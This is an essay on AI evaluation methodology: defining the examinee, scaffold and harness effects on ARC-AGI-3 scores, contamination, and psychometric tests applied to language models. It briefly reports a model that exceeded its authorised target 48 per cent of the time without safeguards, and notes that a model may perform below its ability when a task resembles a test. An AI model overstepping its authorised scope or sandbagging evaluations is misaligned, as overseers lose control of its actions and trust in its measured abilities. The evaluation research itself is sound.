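The best argument against all of this is that many users don't need a theory of capability. Suppose a firm wants a model to read its suppliers' invoices. It tests the model on 400 invoices drawn at random from last month's post, and the model reads 380 (95 per cent) correctly. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the firm can estimate that the model would read roughly 93 to 97 per cent of all such invoices correctly, without having to define "document understanding".

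Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that this kind of inference requires little measurement theory, because it is a statistical estimate. It requires only that the model did not learn from the test items, that the items are independent draws from the same source as future ones, and that there are enough of them. Jo and Wilson's worry about phrasing also applies much less here, because the sample contains the suppliers' own wording.

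Wider conclusions need more. The following table applies Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme to the firm's invoices.

| Conclusion | What the firm must add to the score |
|---|---|
| The model will do as well on more invoices from these suppliers | Nothing, if the sample meets the three conditions |
| It will do as well on invoices from other suppliers | Evidence that performance holds up on different sets of invoices and under other ways of scoring |
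| It is good at understanding documents | An argument that invoices, and this way of scoring them, represent that ability |
| The firm should let it approve payments | A decision rule that reflects the cost of errors, treats suppliers fairly and does no wider harm |

The reply works for a stable stream of work that the firm can sample, including for choosing between two models to do that work. It can also work for new suppliers if the firm samples their invoices. But the firm cannot sample tasks that do not exist yet, and a success rate does not explain why a model fails. To predict performance on future tasks or explain failures, the firm needs some account of what the tasks have in common and what they require.

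### Where the list of attributes comes from

Designers can take their list of competencies from human psychology, from an analysis of a job (as *L2-Bench* partly does) or from the behaviour of machines. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) takes the last approach and proposes attributes such as sycophancy and a tendency to confabulate, which it treats as patterns of behaviour without implying inner experience. Factor analysis also starts from machine behaviour, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that the results depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

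The most prominent list based on human abilities is the set of AI Capability Indicators that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in trial form in June 2025. The nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge and memory, critical thinking and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), vision, object handling, and robot intelligence. Each has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to full human equivalence.

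The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues for measuring abilities rather than tasks. A modern economy contains thousands of distinct work tasks, most of which draw on several abilities at once, while the basic abilities are few. Human abilities are also "relatively fixed over time", so scales based on them should last longer than a benchmark that new models soon master. Freiesleben also argues for starting from human theories, because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway.

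The ratings have become outdated faster than the list. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, before it could rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, and placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* reports that language models were only at level 1 for problem solving, below older programs that follow explicit rules, but that rating is long out of date.

Borrowing the list assumes that abilities that occur together in people also occur together in machines, which needs to be tested. Each of the indicators' ratings also describes the best that AI in general can do. Language models led the language scale, while AlphaZero, a game-playing system, was among the leaders for creativity. A single system may therefore not have the combination of abilities in the ratings, whereas a person has all nine at once. This matters when a later OECD paper compares AI's capabilities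 in the nine domains with the requirements of occupations, since a job may need several of them together.

Good tests do not yet exist for many levels of the scales, so the OECD fills the gaps with expert judgment. In a chapter for the same project, Greiff and Dörendahl recommend a stricter standard, using only skills whose importance is widely agreed and whose test items have an explicit statistical link to the underlying trait. The OECD also used some discretion in choosing the indicators, drafting a tenth for consciousness but leaving it out of the release.

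### The attributes in the fault-diagnosis example

The software company needs a competency model because it will keep writing new kinds of programs and wants to know why its agent fails. If the agent worked only on programs like those in the company's records, a random sample of past faults would be enough. The company draws its list of attributes from the work of its own engineers and settles on two.

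"Diagnosing faults" means working out where a fault is and what causes it. "Using tools" means using the software provided to run the program, search its files and read its logs. The company keeps the two apart because better tools might fix one kind of failure and not the other. It could merge them if it never meant to change the agent's tools. It treats both as summaries of what the agent does across many programs, and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the model.

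Most of the company's tasks require both attributes. A correct diagnosis is then evidence of both, but a wrong one does not show which was lacking, so the test will also need some tasks that make little demand on tools. The main claim reads:

> Given a Python program it has not seen before and a report of a fault in it, this agent, with its stated model, tools and settings, correctly locates the fault and explains its cause in at least eight cases out of ten.

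A supporting claim is that the agent can use the tools to get the information a diagnosis requires, and can recover when a command fails. The company chose eight out of ten because it thinks that below this rate its engineers would lose more time checking diagnoses than they saved. The claim does not cover repairs, which the engineers will make themselves. An agent that patched the program without identifying the cause would not count as having diagnosed the fault.

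## Deciding what counts as the examinee

The software company's claim is about "this agent, with its stated model, tools and settings". Teachers don't have to specify their pupils like this, or decide whether a pupil's memory counts as part of the pupil, because a pupil is one person who stays the same person throughout the exam. Equipment can still matter for human examinees. In Britain, for example, a learner who passes the driving test in an automatic car gets a licence for automatics only.

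AI evaluators must decide what counts as the examinee. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until software feeds it text. That software may keep or delete the model's earlier reasoning, give it a search tool, run ten copies at once or block some of its answers. ECD offers little help with this decision because its competency model describes the attributes of an examinee the designers have already identified. ECBD covers part of the problem with its adaptation module, in which designers must specify how they prepare a model for the items.

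### Six possible examinees

| Examinee | What its scores can support | What they cannot support alone |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | What people could get out of the model, if evaluators try many ways of running it and training it further | How the model will behave in a particular product |
| A model with a fixed prompt | How well it answers such questions when they come in this form | What it can do with other prompts or with tools |
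| A model with a scaffold and tools | How often this combination completes such tasks | How the model would do in another scaffold |
| A team of agents | What the team achieves within its budget | What one of the agents could do alone |
| A deployed product with safeguards | What customers will get | What the model could do if someone removed the safeguards |
| A person working with a model | Whether people do better with the model than without it, given a comparison group | What the model does unsupervised |

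Claims about the weights are the hardest to test, because every test needs a prompt and some software, and because anyone who has the weights can change them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to a competition run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks. The entry used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. To fit it onto limited hardware, Frieder removed some of its specialised sub-networks and stored others at lower precision. In one submission, the software swapped in differently trained weights after six hours, so the examinee changed during the test.

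For one of the two benchmarks, Frieder's system also used several agents, which wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces. A "refiner" then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The score of 87.22 on that benchmark's public leaderboard is therefore evidence about the whole system, but little evidence about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on its own.

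The difference between a model and a product matters most for safety. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time "without production safeguards". This is useful evidence about the model's tendencies, but customers use the model with the safeguards on and may see such behaviour less often.

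A score for a model alone also doesn't show how well a person would do with its help. A programmer who catches the model's mistakes may do better with it than either would alone, but one who accepts every suggestion may do worse than they would without it.

### The two scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

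ARC Prize had explained the two setups in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. It calls both setups harnesses, but they are also partly scaffolds, because they manage the model's memory as well as present the games. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

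According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 per cent therefore supports a claim about how well it learns new games of this kind when it must rely on its own notes. The 100 per cent supports the claim that people who use it through OpenAI's interface with both features switched on can expect it to learn such games about as efficiently as a typical person, or more so.

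Neither score comes from a setup in which the model could write and run its own code. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in such a setup, and treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such tools. ARC Prize also doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

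Scores on the benchmark rose quickly. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* still reported only 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Six months later, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 per cent even on the standard setup.

But the apparent speed depends on the choice of examinee. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent in July and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in September, a jump of 92 points in under two months. On ARC Prize's own harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, or 55 points. The other 37 points came with the change of harness. OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent figure in the opening summary of its launch announcement without saying which harness produced it.

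### Separating the model from the scaffold

In the Stanford textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) treat evaluation results as a table with a row for each "subject" and a column for each task. According to the chapter *Data*, the subject in a knowledge test is usually a single language model. In an agent benchmark, it is a model combined with a scaffold, because the scaffold's search strategy, tool use and error recovery contribute substantially to performance. A model's estimated ability on such a benchmark therefore partly reflects the scaffold.

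The book also shows how to split the variance of scores into parts with different sources, such as the test taker and the item. The same method can separate the model from the scaffold. Suppose evaluators run several models in each of several scaffolds, more than once, on the same tasks. The score of model m in scaffold s on run r is then

X_msr = μ + α_m + β_s + (αβ)_ms + ε_msr

Here μ is the overall average, α_m is how far the model lies above or below it, and β_s is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, (αβ)_ms, is how much better or worse this model does in this scaffold than the two separate effects predict. The last term is run-to-run noise. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

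σ²_X = σ²_m + σ²_s + σ²_ms + σ²_ε

Which of these parts count as error depends on the claim. For a claim about one model in one scaffold, the only error is noise, which more runs will reduce. For a claim that one model is better than another across scaffolds, the interaction between model and scaffold is also error. If every model runs r times in each of k scaffolds, the error variance of a model's average in this comparison is σ²_ms/k + σ²_ε/(kr). More runs per scaffold shrink only the second term, so an evaluator who tests every model in a single scaffold cannot tell how much the choice of scaffold affected the ranking.

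In the following invented example, each score is the average of enough runs to make noise negligible.

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 50 | 84 | 67 |
| Average | 55 | 77 | 66 |

Model A leads by 10 points in the plain scaffold, but Model B leads by 14 in the rich one. The ranking reverses because the interaction between model and scaffold is larger than the model effect. Relative to the mean score of 66, the model effects are −1 for A and +1 for B, while the scaffold effects are −11 for plain and +11 for rich. Adding the effects to the mean gives a predicted score of 66 − 1 − 11 = 54 for Model A in the plain scaffold. Its actual score is 60, so the interaction there is +6, and it is either +6 or −6 in each of the other cells. The four scores have a variance of 158, of which the models account for 1, the scaffolds for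 121 and the interaction for 36.

Something similar may have happened on ARC-AGI-3. Another of Mowshowitz's posts that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's leaderboard has GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, presumably also with an adapter.

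This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. A lead of 2.3 points at the top of the scale is small, and ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so its figures include no estimate of the noise. Adapters also differ between developers, so nobody can separate the model's effect on these scores from the adapter's.

### Settings, attempts and versions

Evaluators have more to specify than the model and the scaffold. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that the prompt format, inference settings and execution context are also part of what an evaluation measures. They note that a model trained with a particular chat format may fail dramatically on raw text.

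One such setting is how much a model reasons before it acts. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the highest reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent at "low". Oddly, it scored higher with reasoning off (35.2 per cent) than at "low". With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at all six levels. So a full description of the examinee on the Standard harness also needs to include the reasoning level, although the level hardly matters with the adapter.

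The number of attempts can matter just as much. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, this is 83 per cent. But a model that always solves the same 30 per cent of tasks and never solves the others will stay at 30 per cent however often it tries. A best-of-five score is relevant only to users who can recognise the right answer among the five.

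Token and time limits belong in the definition of the examinee because an agent that runs out of either may fail a task it could otherwise have finished. ARC Prize sets token limits in a configuration file for each model, along with the model's name and reasoning level. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 entry had nine hours on a single graphics card. Its score of 75.56 applies to that budget, and a larger budget might have raised it.

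A model's name may not identify it either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 3.26 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and a version with "1017" added to its name scored 5.81 per cent in October. Readers can tell these two apart by name, but if a developer updates a model without changing the name, evaluators may unknowingly combine results from two examinees, and a customer may rely on scores from a model that is no longer available. Evaluators can guard against this by requesting a fixed version where the developer offers one and recording the date of every run.

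### Uniform conditions or each model's best

Uniform conditions make comparisons simple. If every model gets the same prompt, memory and tools, a higher score can't be due to a better scaffold.

The same conditions may suit some models much better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC Prize's official harness in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

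OpenAI says that it trains and deploys its models with both features, and that evaluators should test them the same way. It has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed an even larger gap in percentage points. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning makes the game harder for the model than it was for them. ARC Prize answers that a future general intelligence should manage with only its own notes. That may be so, but it is an argument for measuring a particular ability that most users don't need a model to have.

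When conditions are tuned, a developer could build a scaffold that contains hints about the benchmark, or put far more work into its own model than into a rival's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposed banning setups that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general-purpose settings if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

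The two scores compared in that article's headline also came from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent was its verified score on a set that ARC Prize keeps largely secret. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the largely secret set.

Chollet's rule works well for buyers, who will use a model with its developer's general settings and care little about how it performs without them. Researchers who want to compare the models themselves would learn more by testing them on several shared scaffolds, because one scaffold isn't enough to estimate how model and scaffold interact. This is expensive, since a single run of GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning level on the Standard harness cost about $26,000.

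To support a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, evaluators need to try hard to get its best performance, with custom scaffolds if necessary. One success shows that the model can do the task with that scaffold, but a failure may only mean that the scaffold was poor, or that the model performed below its ability because the task resembled a test. In July, a reader could have concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 per cent that it was bad at puzzle games, when much of the problem was its missing memory.

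### The examinee in the fault-diagnosis example

The software company tests the agent as its engineers will use it, and writes the following specification before anyone designs a task.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version, with its full name and the date of each run on record |
| Instructions | The company's everyday prompt, with no hints about the test |
| Scaffold | The current release of the company's agent software, which keeps the model's reasoning between steps and summarises long histories |
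| Tools | File search, log reading, and a private copy of the program to run and edit; no internet access |
| Sampling settings | The developer's defaults, including the reasoning level |
| Attempts | One diagnosis per fault |
| Budget | 30 minutes and 500,000 tokens per fault; no diagnosis within the limits counts as a failure |
| Safeguards | The developer's usual filters; a refusal counts as a failure |
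| Human help | None |

The agent may edit its copy of the program because engineers often test a hunch by changing a line and running the program again. It gets one attempt at each fault because the engineers would otherwise have to check several diagnoses. To measure noise, the company will run the whole test three times and average the scores, without picking the best diagnosis for each fault.

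The engineers are not part of the examinee, so the results won't show whether they work faster with the agent's help. To find that out, the company would need a separate study in which some engineers work without the agent. If the company changes the model, the scaffold or the tools, it will have a new examinee and will need to repeat the test rather than rely on the old result.

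## The sociocognitive view of ability and its fit to machines

Even a full specification of the examinee leaves out how it acquired its abilities. In Mislevy's later work, a score's meaning depends partly on that history. Mislevy developed this view at length in the book *Sociocognitive Foundations of Educational Measurement* (2018) and more briefly in *Sociocognitive and Argumentation Perspectives on Psychometric Modeling in Educational Assessment* (2024).

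### Patterns, resources and constructs

People can take part in a conversation, a lesson or a test only because it resembles earlier ones. Mislevy calls the regularities across such occasions LCS patterns, for language, culture and substance. In an exam question about how many grams of water form when 4 grams of hydrogen burn in oxygen, the language patterns include the grammar of the question and the meaning of "grams". The cultural patterns include the convention that the examiner already knows the answer and wants a number. The substance is the chemistry of how hydrogen and oxygen combine.

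These patterns exist across many people, while each person has only their own cognitive resources, which are associations formed in the brain by the situations they have been through. No two people have the same resources, but pupils who have had similar lessons develop similar ones. So a pupil who can solve one problem about reacting quantities can usually solve others, and an assessor can summarize this regularity as a construct and assign each pupil a level of it, θ.

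Mislevy treats the ability parameter θ as part of the assessor's model, not a quantity in the pupil's head, so a construct summarises behaviour rather than causing it. He still allows assessors to argue as if ability were a fixed trait, but they must then presume that this approximation is good enough for the people, situations and purposes at hand. The approximation may work well for pupils who followed the same syllabus and badly for someone who learned the subject another way.

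### A chemistry test in German

According to Mislevy, an assessment argument uses three kinds of data: the performance, the features of the situation, and what the assessor already knows about the person in relation to that situation. The third kind is easy to overlook because teachers usually know a lot about their classes without having to ask.

Suppose a pupil takes a chemistry test written in German. Beforehand, the examiner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the pupil knows the chemistry behind a question. A pupil who knows the chemistry and can read German has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly, while a pupil who lacks either has a 20 per cent chance by guessing. The table gives the probability, after one answer, that the pupil knows the chemistry.

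| What the examiner knows about the pupil's German | After a correct answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil reads it fluently | 82% | 11% |
| Nothing, so even odds that the pupil reads it | 73% | 36% |
| The pupil cannot read it | 50% | 50% |

If a pupil who reads German fluently answers wrongly, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the pupil is good at chemistry at (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11. If the examiner knows nothing about the pupil's German, a wrong answer is much weaker evidence, because a good chemist may have failed to read the question. If the pupil cannot read German, the answer is no evidence about chemistry. An examiner who already knows that the pupil is an excellent chemist could use the same question to find out whether the pupil reads German.

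*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a new physics test of 21 questions. Three models each took it 30 times, from screenshots of an English translation. GPT-5.2 systematically failed the first question because of a quirk in the translation. An evaluator who didn't know this would have counted those failures as evidence about the model's understanding of physics.

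### The argument for machines

Mislevy's article is about students, but *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a position paper, makes a related case about language models. Test makers calibrate a human test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a model does not come from that population. The construct a test measures may also depend on having a body and a social life.

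1. How well a test taker does on a task depends partly on how well its past experience matches the task.
2. To interpret the score, the assessor must know something about that match.
3. Models acquire their patterns differently from people, and from data that developers often do not disclose.
4. Evaluators therefore need new evidence before they apply a construct validated on people to a model.

There is some direct evidence that the first premise applies to models. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly changed the wording of 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Models' ratings were then significantly less similar to people's than for the original wording, though the size of the drop varied between models. But the premise applies only to a degree. The best models can now learn the unfamiliar puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3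 about as efficiently as people do, so a model may do well on a task that looks quite unlike its training data.

The second premise doesn't hold for every use of a score. For example, the firm that sampled its own invoices doesn't need to know how its model learned to read them. The premise does hold when evaluators want to claim that a model understands documents or can reason.

As for the third premise, developers of most leading commercial models do keep their training data secret, but some open models come with training data that anyone can search. Even then, the data only show what a model could have learned, as a syllabus does for a pupil. It is harder to settle whether models learn so differently from people that human constructs no longer fit them.

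### Human text without human schooling

The best reason to expect human constructs to carry over to models is that models learn from text that people have written. This text is full of LCS patterns, including the language of exams, the conventions for answering them and the contents of textbooks.

Models also learn which human traits go together. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which 14 models were given a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and predicted that person's answers to six others. Across 272 people, the predictions reproduced the pattern of correlations between questionnaires in the human data but exaggerated their strength. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights. They had clearly learned a good deal about how people differ, but this doesn't mean that the same traits organise a model's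 own behaviour.

Models also learn without a school's sequence of lessons. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Sachan, 2026) used knowledge space theory to compare eight models with real mathematics learners. In this theory, people must master a concept's prerequisites before the concept itself. For example, a pupil who can work out 402 − 138 can normally also work out 52 − 38, so a teacher need not test both.

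Sachan found that the models frequently violated such dependencies and failed to use related knowledge in the prompt when answering questions that depended on it. The models also didn't share a structure of their own, since what they knew overlapped little. These problems, which accuracy scores did not reveal, mean that evaluators can't assume that success on an advanced problem implies success on the basic ones, or that what they learn about one model's gaps will apply to another.

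The lack of a body may matter too, though the evidence is less clear. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Each question had four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but on average they got all four versions of a question right only 85.8 per cent of the time.

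Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the remaining wrong answers. An examiner would hardly think to check whether a human mathematician can count mugs, because people learn to count objects long before they study mathematics. But the benchmark cannot show how common such gaps are, since its creators chose questions partly because a model's failure on them would be surprising. The failures may come from how models process images rather than from their lack of a body.

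### Test questions in the training data

A pupil who has seen the exam paper beforehand may answer correctly without knowing the subject. Contamination, where the test's questions or answers are in a model's training data, can let the model do the same.

Contamination makes correct answers less informative, whereas a language barrier mainly makes wrong answers less informative. In the chemistry example, suppose the pupil reads German fluently but has an even chance of having seen the answers before the test, in which case they are certain to answer correctly. A correct answer now raises the probability that the pupil knows the chemistry to only 61 per cent, instead of 82. A wrong answer still lowers it to 11 per cent, because a pupil who gets the question wrong cannot have seen the answers.

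Examiners keep exam papers secret until the day of the exam, but AI evaluators often have to use questions that have been online for years, with models whose training data they can't inspect. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders prepare for contamination. Writing new questions only deals with exact copies, and a model may also have read thousands of similar questions. People accept that human candidates practise on past papers, but a model can practise on far more of them.

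The models may have produced Schröder and colleagues' result because they had learned people's reactions to the original scenarios from published research, or merely because they were more sensitive than people to small changes in wording. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Comparing answers on exams

If people and models draw on the same ability, questions that are hard for people should tend to be hard for models too. García-Hidalgo (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this on Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The twelve configurations tested were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three sizes of Claude 4.5, each with two prompts. These models came out in late 2025, so their training data is unlikely to include the exams.

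The best configuration got 94.8 per cent of 839 questions right. García-Hidalgo ranked the 828 questions with complete data by the share of people who answered correctly, then by the share of models that did, and found a correlation of 0.40 between the two rankings. Some mismatch would arise even if the models were just stronger candidates, because they answer so many questions correctly that few are left to tell apart by difficulty. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models that differed from people only by being uniformly better on a single scale of ability. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63, well above the observed 0.40.

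This suggests that difficulty for a model partly differs from difficulty for a person. The estimate is limited, however, because all twelve configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so any ranking of difficulty among the models rests on the other 160. Each configuration also took the exams only once, and all twelve came from two developers. García-Hidalgo found no clear evidence that the models, when wrong, chose the most common human wrong answer more or less often than the plausibility of the options would predict.

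Other researchers looked for the individual questions on which people and models part ways. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used a method that exam boards apply to find unfair questions. A mathematics question has differential item functioning if, for example, pupils with weaker language skills do worse on it than other pupils who are equally good at mathematics. In one version of the method, the probability P of a correct answer to a question is

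logit P = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

Here logit P is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, R is the number of other questions the test taker got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, a student and a chatbot with the same score on the rest of the test are equally likely to answer this question correctly. A non-zero β₂ means one group has an advantage, and a non-zero β₃ means the size of this advantage depends on R.

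Zeinfeld and colleagues applied the method to a 22-question chemistry test, using answers from 931 school students and six chatbots that each took it 20 times. Average scores were similar, at about 71 per cent for the students and 76 per cent for the chatbots. But the method flagged ten questions. The chatbots did better on four of these than expected from their other answers, and worse on the other six.

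| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

On a university entrance exam, the method flagged ten of 40 questions. The exact counts call for some caution, because 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students, and the chatbots included both old and new versions. But the students and chatbots had quite different strengths, even though their average scores were similar. The students would have scored higher than the chatbots on a test with more questions like number 6, so the comparison depends on the mix of questions, which the test's makers chose with only students in mind.

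### Questionnaires about personality and work

Researchers can check more directly whether constructs carry over to models by using questionnaires, because they already know how people's answers cluster. People's answers to items about the same trait tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis of models' answers can then show whether the same clusters appear.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, did this with two personality questionnaires and three models. They concluded that the questionnaires did not validly measure similar constructs in the models, and that the models might not have those constructs. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) reports a similar result for a questionnaire about styles of humour. None of six models reproduced its four constructs, whereas different subsamples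 of the human participants gave very consistent results.

Models can nevertheless look as if they have stable traits. If every item on a questionnaire resembles "I am talkative", a model that tends to agree with any statement will seem reliably extraverted. Reversed items such as "I am quiet" reveal this response bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compares language models with people on instruments that differ in how well they separate traits from response bias. Models were more consistent than people on the instruments that did this worst, but response bias had inflated the models' consistency. On the instruments that did it best, the models' consistency fell to about zero, while people's declined only somewhat.

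Models do better when they play the part of particular people. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) had three recent models answer as simulated people and compared 16 correlations between traits with those in human data. Gemini 3.5 Flash preserved 13, Claude Sonnet 5 preserved 11 and DeepSeek V4-Pro preserved 10, and no model reversed any. But two tests of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer, correlated at only 0.36 in people and at between 0.88 and 0.97 in the simulations whose scores varied on both tests. The models may be giving each simulated person one general level of reflectiveness, whereas real people are less consistent from one test to the other.

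*Plausible but Not Valid* (August 2026), an audit of models that answered workplace questionnaires as simulated survey respondents, also found partial success. The models' answers preserved the factor structure of the items about work performance. For a questionnaire on work engagement, the similarity between the models' factors and the human ones averaged 0.859, where 1 would be a perfect match, but random answers would have scored 0.764 on a questionnaire with that number of items and factors.

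The audit also checked whether pairs of subscales could be distinguished, by comparing correlations between items on different subscales with correlations between items on the same one. In the human data, 4 of 12 pairs failed this check. Only one model, a large version of Qwen 3.5, matched the human rate. If simulated answers don't distinguish two subscales that people's answers do, a researcher relying on the simulation could conclude that two attitudes always go together when real employees often hold one without the other.

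If researchers don't find the human factors in a model, the model may have no stable structure, or it may have one that human questionnaires were not built to detect. Designers can look for such a structure by writing items for models from the start, but they would still have to compare the answers with what the models do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) did this and found that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour, even on a questionnaire made for them.

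## Designing families of tasks

Tests made for people can mislead when a model takes them, so AI evaluators often need new tasks, usually a lot of them. ECD designers describe a family of tasks, then produce individual tasks from the description, rather than writing tasks one at a time.

### A PADI design pattern

The description starts as a design pattern in the domain modeling layer. Principled Assessment Designs for Inquiry (PADI), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation to help people design tests of scientific inquiry, borrowed the idea of design patterns from architecture and software engineering. Mislevy and Riconscente reproduce a PADI pattern called "Model Elaboration", for tasks in which students connect a scientific model to a real situation or to other models.

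| Slot | What designers enter | Entry in "Model Elaboration" |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The basic idea | Applying given scientific models to situations and extending them |
| Rationale | The warrant for treating such tasks as evidence | Models are general schemes for use in many circumstances, and students use and gain knowledge by working with them |
| Focal attributes | The skills to measure | Matching a situation to the parts of a model; linking similar models; joining models into a broader one; insight into concepts within a model |
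| Additional attributes | Other things a task may demand | Familiarity with the type of task; subject knowledge; reasoning within a model; revising a model |
| Potential work products | What students might produce | No entry |
| Potential observations | Qualities of the work that would be evidence | How well the student matches model and situation; whether models at different levels fit together; how correct and complete the explanations are; whether the student sees where a model does not fit, and what follows |
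| Potential rubrics | Ways to score the work | No entry |
| Characteristic features | What every task must have | A real situation and at least one suitable model, with the details of the match left to work out |
| Variable features | What task writers may change | Familiar or unfamiliar context; model given or produced by the student; experiments or research needed or not; one model or several; how closely model and data agree |

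A task from this pattern might give students a simple model of how fox and rabbit numbers affect each other, along with twenty years of counts from a real forest. The students would match the counts to the parts of the model and identify what the model leaves out, such as hunting. Their work product could be a labelled diagram or a short essay.

A student who knows nothing about ecology may fail the fox task despite being good at working with models. For each additional attribute, designers decide whether to assume that students have it, measure it together with the focal one, or keep it out of the task. For example, they can hand out a formula sheet if they don't want to test whether students remember formulas. In the graduate course that Mislevy and Riconscente use as their main example, students write an essay analysing an existing test of their choice, so a weak essay is less likely to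 be due to unfamiliar subject matter.

Some design choices trade one kind of evidence for another. A well-defined problem shows how students carry out a procedure but not how they work out what the problem is. An open-ended problem shows how they approach it, but gives little evidence about procedures if they never get started.

### From a pattern to interchangeable items

A task model uses some of the options listed in a design pattern. The variable features become task model variables, each with a set of allowed values. In the graduate course, these variables include the length of the essay and the student's familiarity with the material. A task specification then gives the final plan for one task. In some mathematics tests, the last step happens during the exam, when software puts new numbers into a fixed problem structure.

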